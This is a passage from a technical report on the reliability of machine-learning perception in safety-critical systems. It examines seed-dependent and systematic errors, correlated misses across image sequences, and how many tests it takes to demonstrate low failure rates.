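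Finding a group does not always identify the cause either. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes a method for networks that first recognise simple concepts and then combine them into an answer. The method separates groups in which the network gets a concept wrong from those in which it gets every concept right but the combination is rare. For example, a network might miss a wheelchair's wheels, or it might recognise both the wheels and a raincoat but have been trained on very few images that contain both. More images of wheels would help only in the first case.

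Sometimes the cause is clear. Developers of self-driving cars train detectors on sensor data in which people have drawn a box around each object. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces misplaced boxes in three datasets to an annotation process that did not fully account for the objects' own movement. The boxes were off mainly along the direction of travel, and the error grew with the object's motion. Nearby objects, which matter most for safety, were as badly affected as distant ones. The researchers could correct the boxes by compensating for the movement, which is the kind of repair that the definition of a systematic failure describes.

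### What targeted retraining achieves

In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) retrained networks after finding groups of images that each network often misclassified. Their program describes each image by attributes such as colour, background and lighting, and lists the combinations on which a network does worst. One network, which sorted images into five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, tended to confuse white teddy bears with polar bears. To retrain the networks, the researchers added images that matched the worst groups or, for comparison, the same number of images chosen at random. Higher scores in the table are better.

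| Task | Before | With random extra images | With targeted extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Estimating body poses | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

The bear classifier's error rate fell from 22.0% to 16.1% with 500 targeted images, and to 18.3% with 500 random ones. A developer who had not identified any cause could therefore have achieved nearly two thirds of the improvement. Even with targeted images, the error rate was still almost three quarters of the original, though further rounds of retraining might lower it more. Targeting made a much bigger difference for the detector, which hardly benefited from random images.

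Some of the error groups may have arisen by chance. Chen and colleagues count any combination of attributes with at least ten images as an error group if the network's accuracy on it is more than 20 percentage points below average. If the average accuracy is 78%, five mistakes in ten images are enough. If errors were random, nearly 5% of groups of ten would qualify, and the program examines a very large number of combinations. It listed 1,086 error groups for the bear classifier alone.

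Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *GH-ESD*. They write down a possible cause, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", score how well each object fits the description, and check whether errors become more common as the fit improves. "Very distant cars" failed this test, although distance seems an obvious reason to miss a car. There were too few examples of cars hidden behind trees to reach a result.

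Zhang and colleagues tried to correct a detector's errors on partly hidden bicycles. The detector scored 27.2 out of 100 on bicycles before retraining. Further training on all the bicycle images in a public dataset raised the score to 28.6, while giving extra weight to the partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.6. This is good evidence that the detector had a specific, removable weakness. But the scores cover only bicycles, so they don't show whether the detector got worse at finding other objects.

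### Errors that depend on a random seed

Chance can enter during training, when inputs arrive, and when the finished network runs. Chance in training affects which inputs the network gets wrong, but chance in the arrival of inputs does not. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and changed only the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. The data, labels and architecture were the same every time, so they cannot explain why some runs classified an image correctly and others did not.

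The overall error rate hardly depended on the seed. Jordan estimated that its standard deviation between runs was only 0.033 percentage points on new images of the same kind. Choosing a lucky seed barely helped. When he split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. But the error rate varied several times more on images that differed markedly from the training data, such as sketches rather than photographs.

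A developer can therefore remove the error on the first image by retraining with new seeds, which would take about three attempts on average. But the new network will get about as many other images wrong.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that a tiny change to one starting weight can change a network's errors. They trained a network with about 90% accuracy, then repeated the training with every random choice held fixed and one starting weight changed by the smallest amount the computer can represent (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). After three passes through the training data, the two networks' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points. Their final accuracies were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but over many such runs the variation was nearly as large as with entirely different random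 starts. Networks from different random starts disagreed on 10.7% of the test images.

In a sense, every resulting error has a deterministic cause, because changing one digit of a weight would have led to a different set of errors. But neither value of the weight is a mistake, and no reviewer could have told which was better, so this kind of cause gives the developer nothing to correct.

Other errors do not depend on the seed. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in sets of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. They found images that all 50 copies got wrong, and they attribute these errors to a bias that the copies share. The copies disagreed on other images, from 1.2% in the most consistent set, which classified blood cells, to 50% in the least consistent,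 which classified breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound networks had only 546 training images, compared with nearly 12,000 for the blood cells.

The seed matters most for borderline cases. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that the decisions about patients that changed with the seed were clustered near the threshold at which a doctor would act, and that fewer decisions changed with more training data.

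Redesign can reduce seed-dependent errors in a different way. Lockfisch and colleagues combined up to ten copies of a model and accepted an answer only if all of them agreed. This made the accepted answers more accurate, since the copies usually disagree on borderline images, but the system has to pass more cases to a doctor. Requiring agreement doesn't catch errors that every copy makes, and some chest X-rays were still consistently misdiagnosed.

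### Errors that an update creates

Because retraining can move any of a network's failure regions, the new version may fail on inputs that the old one got right.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how much a classifier's predictions change with its training sample, using nine chemistry datasets. They drew random samples from the same training data, trained a classifier on each and compared the classifiers in pairs. The two classifiers in a pair differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

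For one dataset of 242 test molecules, the accuracy differed by 1.8 points and 16.1% of the answers changed. Each molecule is either active or inactive, so every changed answer either corrects an error or creates one. If *c* is the share of corrected errors and *n* the share of new ones, then

$$c + n = 16.1\%, \qquad c - n = 1.8\%$$

which gives about 9.0% for *c* and 7.2% for *n*. Going from the worse classifier to the better one would correct about 22 molecules and spoil about 17. A developer who saw only the improvement in accuracy would think that the update had corrected four errors.

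Prastalo and Jablonka redrew the whole training sample, a larger change than adding a few hundred images. But the effect of a single digit in Summers and Dinneen's experiment suggests that even a tiny addition can rearrange the errors if the developer retrains the network from scratch. Continuing from the existing weights may rearrange them less. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 also warns that reinforcing a model with more examples of known cases can steer it away from behaviour that is rare but real.

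Developers can make updates more stable. Averaging several networks, each trained on a different random sample, reduced the number of changed answers by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy. In the dataset with 242 test molecules, training two networks together and penalising disagreement between them reduced the share of changed answers from 16.1% to 5.7%. Stability makes an update easier to compare with the previous version, but a stable classifier can also repeat the same errors after every update.

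### Images that do not contain the answer

Some errors would remain even with perfect training. Suppose that at 150 metres, a camera produces the same grey smudge for a small child and for a post. In 100 such cases, 30 are children and 70 are posts. The classifier has to give the same answer every time, so it either misses 30 children by reporting a post or raises 70 false alarms by reporting a child.

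In general, if Pr(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the correct answer for input *x* is *y*, no classifier can have an error rate lower than

$$\sum_x \Pr(x)\left(1 - \max_y \Pr(y \mid x)\right)$$

The minimum error rate for the smudges alone is 30%. A safety engineer would still choose to report a child and accept a 70% error rate, because a needless stop is less harmful than a collision. So redesign can change which errors occur even if it can't prevent them all.

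In practice, nobody knows this minimum. Lockfisch and colleagues point out that the ideal classifier cannot be obtained because it requires knowing the true distribution of the data. The labels may also be unreliable. Some conditions in their X-ray data were labelled only as uncertain, and following an earlier protocol, they counted these labels as "present" for three conditions and "absent" for the rest. A prediction that differs from such a label is therefore not necessarily wrong.

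Chen and colleagues looked for inherently difficult inputs by comparing networks. Four detectors of cars and pedestrians shared 86% of their worst error groups on average, while three image classifiers shared only 31%. The researchers infer that detectors fail mainly because the task is difficult, for example when objects are small or partly hidden, and that classifiers' failures are due more to their training data. Their inference is plausible, but detectors would also fail on the same groups if their training data had the same gaps.

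Replacing the network is another way to look for errors that redesign can remove. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two networks, one nearly four times the size of the other. On scans of the retina, the larger one raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, so some of the smaller network's errors were not inherent in the scans. On chest X-rays, accuracy stayed at about 83%. The X-rays or their labels could be limiting accuracy, or size may have been the wrong thing to change.

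Whether an error on an ambiguous image counts as irreducible depends on how much of the machine the developer may redesign. If a car's camera records a smudge that could be a child or a post, retraining the classifier won't resolve the ambiguity. A higher-resolution camera might, and driving more slowly gives the car time to get a clearer image.

### When the same input gets different answers

So far, we have assumed that the finished network always gives the same answer to the same input. Real computers do not always guarantee this, because they round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

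Graphics processors, which run most neural networks, carry out many additions at once and may combine them in a different order each time. The order can also change with the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. The same image can therefore receive slightly different scores depending on what else the processor is doing. These differences can grow during training. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of programs that detect anomalies, found that most of its training runs on graphics processors could differ even with the same random seed.

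In a finished classifier, rounding has much less effect. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation, which can change the answer only if two categories have almost equal scores. Developers can prevent such differences by fixing the batch size and the order of operations, though fixing the order slowed Summers and Dinneen's computations by about 15%. These measures make errors repeatable but not less common.

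Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are different because they usually choose each word at random from a set of probable ones, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse this randomness with chance in training. The researchers sorted problems by difficulty, using 32 sampled answers to each. The resulting lists differed by about 25% between models trained with different seeds, but they also differed by about 20% when the researchers sampled again from a single fixed model. Most of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from the sampling.

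Even so, the errors of language models are not spread evenly over all questions. According to *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), different models tend to fail on the same everyday reasoning problems, and changing a single word can make a problem much easier or harder for them. (People show a similar pattern. Someone who got a problem wrong once was much more likely to get it wrong the second time.)

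An error rate cannot separate fixed errors from random ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore run each task several times and calculate

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*_t is the share of runs in which the system succeeds at task *t*. A system that always fails the same 10% of tasks has a consistency *C* of 1. One that fails every task in 10% of runs has the same error rate but a consistency of only 0.64.

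This distinction matters for a recent result that seems to show a lot of randomness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated runs and variants.

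The lower figure reflects both giving different answers to the same question and failing on one variant but not another. Only the first requires randomness. A model that never varies its answers and gets 19 questions wrong, each in a different family, would be right on 525 of 544 questions (96.5%) and consistently right in 117 of 136 families (86.0%). A model that got one variant wrong in each of those 19 families on every run, with the variant chosen at random each time, would have the same two scores.

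The result shows that one correct answer is weak evidence that the model will answer the next variant correctly. It does not give an error rate for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The errors also show signs of common causes. Questions about visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these questions than on text.

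### Which errors fit the definition

The definition fits best where developers can identify a flaw and correct it, as with the misplaced boxes and the partly hidden bicycles. Errors that every retrained copy makes probably fit too, although the cause may be in the image or the label instead of the network.

Errors that depend on the seed fit the wording of the definition but not the reasoning behind it. They recur until someone changes the network, and retraining can remove any one of them. But according to exida, the standards committee assumed that a correction would last, whereas retraining with another seed mostly replaces one set of errors with another of about the same size. Combining several copies of the network can reduce these errors, but the system then gives no answer in more cases.

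Errors on ambiguous images do not count as systematic if the certifier considers only the classifier, because no change to it would prevent them. They may count if the certifier considers the whole machine, because a better sensor is also a design change. A generative model's random errors do not count as systematic, because the input does not determine whether the answer will be wrong. Switching off the random choice of words would make the model's errors systematic, but the model might then always get a question wrong that it used to get right on some tries.

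A developer can get a rough idea of which of a fixed classifier's errors have a removable cause by training ten copies with different random seeds. If all ten miss the same pedestrian, the developer has reason to look for a cause in the data, the labels or the camera. If only three do, the developer is unlikely to find a specific flaw to correct, and whether the product misses that pedestrian depends largely on which copy the developer sells.

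## Whether errors occur independently of one another

A developer needs to know how often a network errs, why it errs, and whether its errors occur singly or in runs. Errors are independent if one error does not change the chance of another.

Engineers can add error probabilities without assuming that the errors are independent, but they need that assumption to multiply them. If a detector misses 0.0002 of all signs and an aircraft passes two signs per flight, it misses 0.0004 signs per flight on average, whether or not the misses tend to come together. Now suppose a machine has two relays, either of which can stop it, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both relays fail on one demand in a million. If the only cause of failure is a flood that disables both, they fail together on one demand in 1,000.

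Developers of image classifiers often multiply the error probabilities of individual images to estimate how often the whole system will fail. A camera takes many images of the same object, and the system fails only if the network misses the object in most of them.

### Twelve images of one sign

In Pai's example, the aircraft system that looks for "No Entry" signs examines images one at a time. A simple program then collects 12 answers in a row and confirms a sign if at least six are hits, in any order. If seven or more are misses, the crew gets no warning.

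The system has about 1.2 seconds to collect those answers when the aircraft is at its top taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, but the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres for all 12 images, or about 1.6 metres between one image and the next.

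The safety assessment allows a probability of 0.0002 per taxi operation that the system fails to confirm a sign. To find out how good the network must be, Pai treats each image as the toss of a biased coin, with a probability *p* of a miss. If *M* is the number of misses, the binomial formula gives

$$P(M \ge 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

where the first factor counts the ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are the misses. The result reaches the target when *p* is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. At that rate, the chance of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. Adding the chances of eight to twelve misses brings the total to 0.00005, a quarter of the target.

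A system that relied on a single image would need a miss rate of 0.0002, which is 500 times stricter. Given the error rates that Adler and Klaes reported, hardly any network could meet that requirement, but the requirement is easy to meet when the system collects 12 answers.

Pai adapted the example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai reports that the earlier version used a Poisson distribution, allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only five hits. A Poisson distribution approximates counts of rare events among many chances, so it suits 12 images with frequent misses poorly, and Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial formula is more precise. With their numbers, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 0.0004, twice the target. But both versions assume that errors are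 independent, and that assumption matters more than the choice of formula.

### What a small correlation does

Twelve images taken over about one second show almost the same scene. If snow covers half of a sign in the first image, it still covers half in the twelfth. Pai does not calculate how this affects the result, so the figures for correlated misses below are this report's own calculations.

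Suppose that every sign has its own miss rate, low for a clean sign and high for a faded one. Suppose also that these rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.9 and 8.1. The average miss rate is then

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 8.1} = 0.1$$

which is exactly what Pai requires. The correlation between misses on two images of the same sign is

$$\frac{1}{0.9 + 8.1 + 1} = 0.1$$

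This is a weak correlation. If the network misses a sign in one image, the chance that it misses the same sign in another rises from 10% to 19%. The probability of exactly *i* misses becomes

$$P(M = i) = \binom{12}{i}\,\frac{B(i + 0.9,\; 20.1 - i)}{B(0.9,\; 8.1)}$$

where *B* is the beta function. The table gives the results for this case and three others, all with an average miss rate of 0.1.

| Correlation | Chance of a miss, given another miss | Exactly 7 misses | Exactly 8 | 9 or more | Sign not confirmed | Multiple of the target |
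|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 0.000047 | 0.000003 | below 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 0.000161 | 0.000018 | 0.000002 | 0.00018 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.00506 | 0.00207 | 0.00101 | 0.0081 | 41 |
| 1 (all or nothing) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.01, which few test programmes would detect, raises the failure rate almost to the target. With a correlation of 0.1, the system fails about 40 times as often as the target allows, and the average miss rate would have to fall from 10% to just under 1% to meet the target again. In the last row, the network always misses one sign in ten and never misses the others, so collecting 12 answers does not reduce the failure rate.

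The increase is steep because a few difficult signs cause most of the failures. A sign that the network misses in half of all images has a 39% chance of going unconfirmed, nearly 8,000 times the chance for a sign with the average miss rate. If only one sign in 100 were like that, those signs alone would raise the failure rate to almost 20 times the target.

Some patterns of misses are worse than complete correlation. An average miss rate of 0.1 means 1.2 misses per sign. If the misses always came in batches of seven, the system would fail to confirm 1.2/7, or about 17%, of the signs.

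### Pai's defence

Pai admits that the images are not independent. They form a correlated series, and because the network has no memory, it tends to give similar images the same answer. The binomial model's independence condition is therefore not met.

The defence is that the model is used only to set requirements. Developers may not use it to verify that the system meets them, and must instead test the system on realistic sequences of dependent images. This is a good answer to the objection that the method would let a dangerous system through, because the first requirement on Pai's list applies to signs rather than individual images. The average probability of missing a sign must be below 0.0002, and a network that never recognises one sign in ten would fail it, however well it did on single images.

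But Pai also makes the stronger claim that requirements derived from random behaviour describe the tolerable worst case, and that any systematic behaviour that meets them will also meet the target. Pai reasons that random behaviour lies between two extremes, an ideal network that is always right and the worst possible one, which misses the sign in image after image.

The conclusion does not follow. Failure probabilities of 0.00005 and 0.0081 both lie between 0 and 1. With a miss rate of 10% per image, the system can fail to confirm between 0% and 17% of signs, depending on how the misses are distributed, and independent misses give a figure very close to 0%. Meeting the requirements guarantees the target only if they include the one about signs, and in that case that requirement alone guarantees it.

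Another requirement limits the share of misses in a sequence to 0.187, which is one standard deviation above the average. This limit can hardly apply to every sequence, because a network with independent misses at the permitted 10% would break it on about 11% of signs. If it did apply to every sequence, none could contain more than two misses and runs would be harmless.

The method can therefore give a developer the wrong goal. A team that trains its network to a 10% miss rate may discover only in the final test that it needed 1%. That test is also much larger than a test of single images. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer needs 15,000 separate encounters with no misses to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 0.02% of signs. More images of the same signs do not reduce that number.

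### Runs of misses in test data

Measurement can show how strongly misses cluster. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published detailed results for a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking in a driving simulator. One of their requirements was that the detector miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 3% of all groups of five successive images, so they counted the groups in which this happened.

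If misses were independent, the chance of at least two misses in five images would be about 10*p*², because five images contain ten pairs. The third row of the table applies this formula to Borg and colleagues' miss rates for pedestrians within 80 metres.

| | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a pedestrian | 101,493 | 152,186 |
| Misses | 173 | 210 |
| Groups of five with two or more misses, if independent | about 3 | about 3 |
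| Groups of five with two or more misses, as counted | 216 | 201 |

Groups of five images with repeated misses were about 70 times as common as independence predicts. The groups overlap, so the same two neighbouring misses can appear in up to four groups, but the prediction allows for that. On the internal test data, 0.21% of groups had repeated misses, while the detector missed 0.17% of single images. The two percentages would have been equal if the detector had missed either all five images in a group or none. Complete dependence is therefore a better approximation than independence for this detector.

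Most of the clustering occurs because the detector mainly misses partly hidden pedestrians, and a pedestrian who is partly hidden in one image is usually still partly hidden in the next. Of the 191 misses at all distances in the internal test data, 169 were on images of partly hidden pedestrians. There were only 778 such images, 0.6% of the total. The detector missed 22% of the partly hidden pedestrians and less than 0.02% of the rest.

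Borg and colleagues added a filter that rejects objects unlike those in the training data, to stop the car braking for cones and other simple shapes. The filter worked, but it also rejected real pedestrians. On the verification data, the number of groups with repeated misses rose from 201 to 3,499, or 2.3%, which still met the 3% requirement. The filter added 2,762 misses at all distances, and 2,546 of them were on images of men, a concentration that an average miss rate would not show.

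These images are simulated and have very little variety in scenery, so the factor of 70 may not carry over to real roads. Recordings from real roads also suggest that errors are not independent. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated". In one example from a public set of driving recordings, a laser-based detector followed a distant car for some time, lost it for three time steps and then found it again. The car's dark surface probably absorbed the laser light.

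The example also shows how the assumption of independence can cause trouble inside the car. A tracker is a program that follows objects from one image to the next and estimates whether each one is really there. Suppose it is 99.9% sure of the car and expects the detector to miss 5% of the time. If it takes the three misses as independent, its new estimate is

$$\frac{0.05^3 \times 0.999}{0.05^3 \times 0.999 + 0.001} \approx 0.11$$

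The tracker is close to dropping a car that is still there. Motro and Ghosh instead have the tracker allow for the possibility that an object is temporarily undetectable, and the estimate stays at 0.875. Over whole recordings, this raised the tracking score only slightly, from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a stronger one. The gain may have been small because the tracker already accounted for hidden objects.

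Other researchers build runs of misses into their simulations. *PEM* (2023) models the errors of an open-source driving system on 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each. The chance of detecting an object depends on its position, how much of it is visible, and whether the system detected it one step earlier. If *a* is the chance that another miss follows a miss, the average run lasts 1/(1 − *a*) steps. When misses are independent and occur at a rate of 10%, *a* is 0.1 and the average run lasts 1.1 steps. If *a* is 0.9, the average run lasts ten steps, though the overall miss rate can still be 10%.

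### Rain and reflections

Whether errors are independent depends on what causes them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that misjudges an oncoming car's position. If raindrops disturb the measurements, each error can count as independent of the last, given that it is raining. If the car has an unusually reflective surface, the error will recur in every measurement until the car has passed.

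They nevertheless assume independence in their case study, in which an automated car approaches a stopped one. The automated car's tracker drops the stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses without braking can make a crash unavoidable. An approach from 40 km/h spans at most 55 images, so they calculate the probability of 14 misses in 55 images. The detector missed 5.2% of cars directly ahead in uncrowded scenes, and a margin for sampling error raises this to 6.7%. At that rate, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 0.0000115.

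This is cautious in one respect, because 14 scattered misses would seldom make the tracker lose the car. But assuming independence is not cautious, as *The missing link* acknowledges. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it every time, so typical and unusual cars need different formulas. If, for example, the detector never recognised one car in 1,000, perhaps because of an odd shape or load, the probability would be at least 0.001, almost 90 times the calculated figure.

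Long runs of missed detections also affect a moving car's safety the most. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate above about 75% prevented no more collisions, whereas the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the car stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of simulations ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the car treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late.

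A monitor can at least look for runs of errors. *TRIM* (2026) describes a program that watches the internal activity of a laser-based detector over a sequence of measurements for signs that it is missing an object or is about to. The paper presents the program as a lightweight warning signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

### Counting encounters instead of images

Engineers can still assign a failure probability when errors on different images are dependent, but they have to count encounters rather than images. If each encounter with a sign or a pedestrian is one demand, the system either handles it or fails, and engineers don't need to model the number of misses within it. They can then use the share of failed encounters in the failure budget's sum.

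Hardware calculations already allow for runs of failures. A stuck valve fails repeatedly, so engineers calculate the chance that it is already stuck. Runs of errors therefore don't prove that misclassifications differ from random failures, but they do mean that the arithmetic for independent parts can't be applied to images.

In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate how often an automated car will crash by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. They treat the two as independent, although bad weather could increase both. Suppose it rains a tenth of the time, and rain makes errors ten times as frequent and dangerous situations five times as frequent. Multiplying the two averages would then give less than half the true crash rate. The model lets engineers avoid much of this underestimate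 by doing the calculation separately for different driving conditions and adding up the results.

The encounters may also depend on one another. If an airport paints all its signs in the same unusual shade, a network that misses one of them will probably miss the others, so 15,000 test encounters at that airport would provide little evidence of how well the network recognizes signs elsewhere. The same problem affects copies of a model, which all make the same errors, and redundant channels, such as a camera and a radar that both have trouble with wheelchair users.

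## Whether a measured error rate holds in operation

A developer who measures a low error rate at one airport has to show that the test was large enough to prove the rate. The developer also needs a reason to expect the same rate at other airports and in later years. This is harder, because the rate can change while the network stays the same, as it did between the day and night customers.

### How many tests a low rate requires

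The 3/*n* rule, or zero-failure rule, applies to independent encounters. It requires so many of them that a system with a failure rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all without a failure:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The exact answer is 14,978 encounters for Pai's target of 0.0002 per sign, and 29,956 for 0.0001, the limit for SIL 4.

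A good system can easily fail such a test, since one miss is enough. Developers can allow a few misses if they test for longer. The table gives the test sizes for the 0.0002 target, and the chance that a system passes if its true rate is better than required.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing at half the target rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
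| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 57% | over 99% |

Pai arrives at a different number, 26,393 samples, from Hoeffding's inequality. This limits how far a measured average is likely to lie from the true one, whatever the distribution of the data:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

*ε* is the tolerated difference and *δ* is the probability of exceeding it. Pai sets *δ* to 0.001 and *ε* to 0.012, which is half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 per image and the rate of 0.124 at which the system would only just meet its target. The 26,393 samples are therefore single images, enough to show that the network misses about one image in ten but not that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000.

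Pai acknowledges that the inequality is pessimistic. The usual normal approximation would require about 6,800 images. The inequality is hardly usable for rare failures, because a tolerance of 0.0001 would require 380 million signs. At the same 99.9% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires about 34,500 signs to rule out a rate of 0.0002.

The rule also works for hours of operation. The 300 million failure-free hours that Braband and Schäbe give for SIL 4 are 3 divided by 10⁻⁸, the highest hourly failure rate that SIL 4 permits. Their three million hours for SIL 1 are based on 10⁻⁶, the strictest rate in the SIL 1 band, whereas the highest rate SIL 1 permits would require only 300,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would need about eight years to collect 300 million hours, and any software update during that time would restart the count.

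### What prior evidence can add

Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, drew attention to this limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could demonstrate their reliability on its own. It gives the example of fatal car accidents, which human drivers in the United States had at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a fatal accident.

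Zhao and colleagues respond with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. When failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete one. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a probability *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal *ε*. Of the priors consistent with that statement, the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

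For a test without failures, the worst prior puts the probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *p*, the limit that the developer wants to claim. Among the good rates, *ε* makes a clean test least likely. Among the bad ones, a rate just above *p* makes it most likely. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

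The table shows how many trials it takes to bring *C* to 95%. The goal for the car is a rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, and the goal for the signs is a rate ten times lower than the target.

| Belief before the test that the system meets the goal | Fatality-free miles to match human drivers | Signs without a miss to show a rate of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
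| None used (zero-failure rule) | 275 million | 15,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 4,200 |
| 10% | 476 million | 28,600 |

A strong prior belief thus reduces the testing needed by nearly three quarters, but someone has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could rest on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it contains no machine learning. A network has no comparable support. Its developer could hardly be 90% sure that it is ten times better than required without testing it, and the developer must not count the same test twice. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, acknowledges that the most demanding targets would require very strong prior beliefs.

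Even one failure can distort the calculation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows an automated car's next manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by overlooking a danger or by intervening needlessly, and a coarse log may record that it failed but not how. In the worst case, less detailed records give an assessor more confidence, contrary to what one would expect.

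If the assessor knows that the monitor missed a danger, a sceptic can argue that a good monitor might err almost only by intervening needlessly, so the failure suggests that this monitor is not a good one. The guaranteed confidence then falls to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it. An assessor who knows only that some error occurred cannot draw this inference, and regains confidence after a finite number of failure-free trials. Salako and Muhammad call such conclusions from coarse data "dangerously optimistic". Their solution is to justify a minimum rate for each type of error, which makes the number of extra trials finite whether or not the assessor knows which type occurred.

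They also concede that the monitor's successive decisions are at best approximately independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for possible dependence by including a separate, unknown probability that one failure follows another.

### Testing a railway obstacle detector

If the network is only one part of a redundant system, its own error-rate target can be much easier to test. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) tolerate a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for an unstaffed freight train reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle. To achieve this, they combine six camera channels in three pairs, and the train treats the track as clear only if all six agree.

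If each channel missed 4% of obstacles independently of the others, all six would miss the same obstacle about four times in a billion. This figure depends entirely on that independence, so Gleirscher and colleagues would build one channel of each pair without AI, or train the pair's two networks differently, and check for independence with a statistical test.

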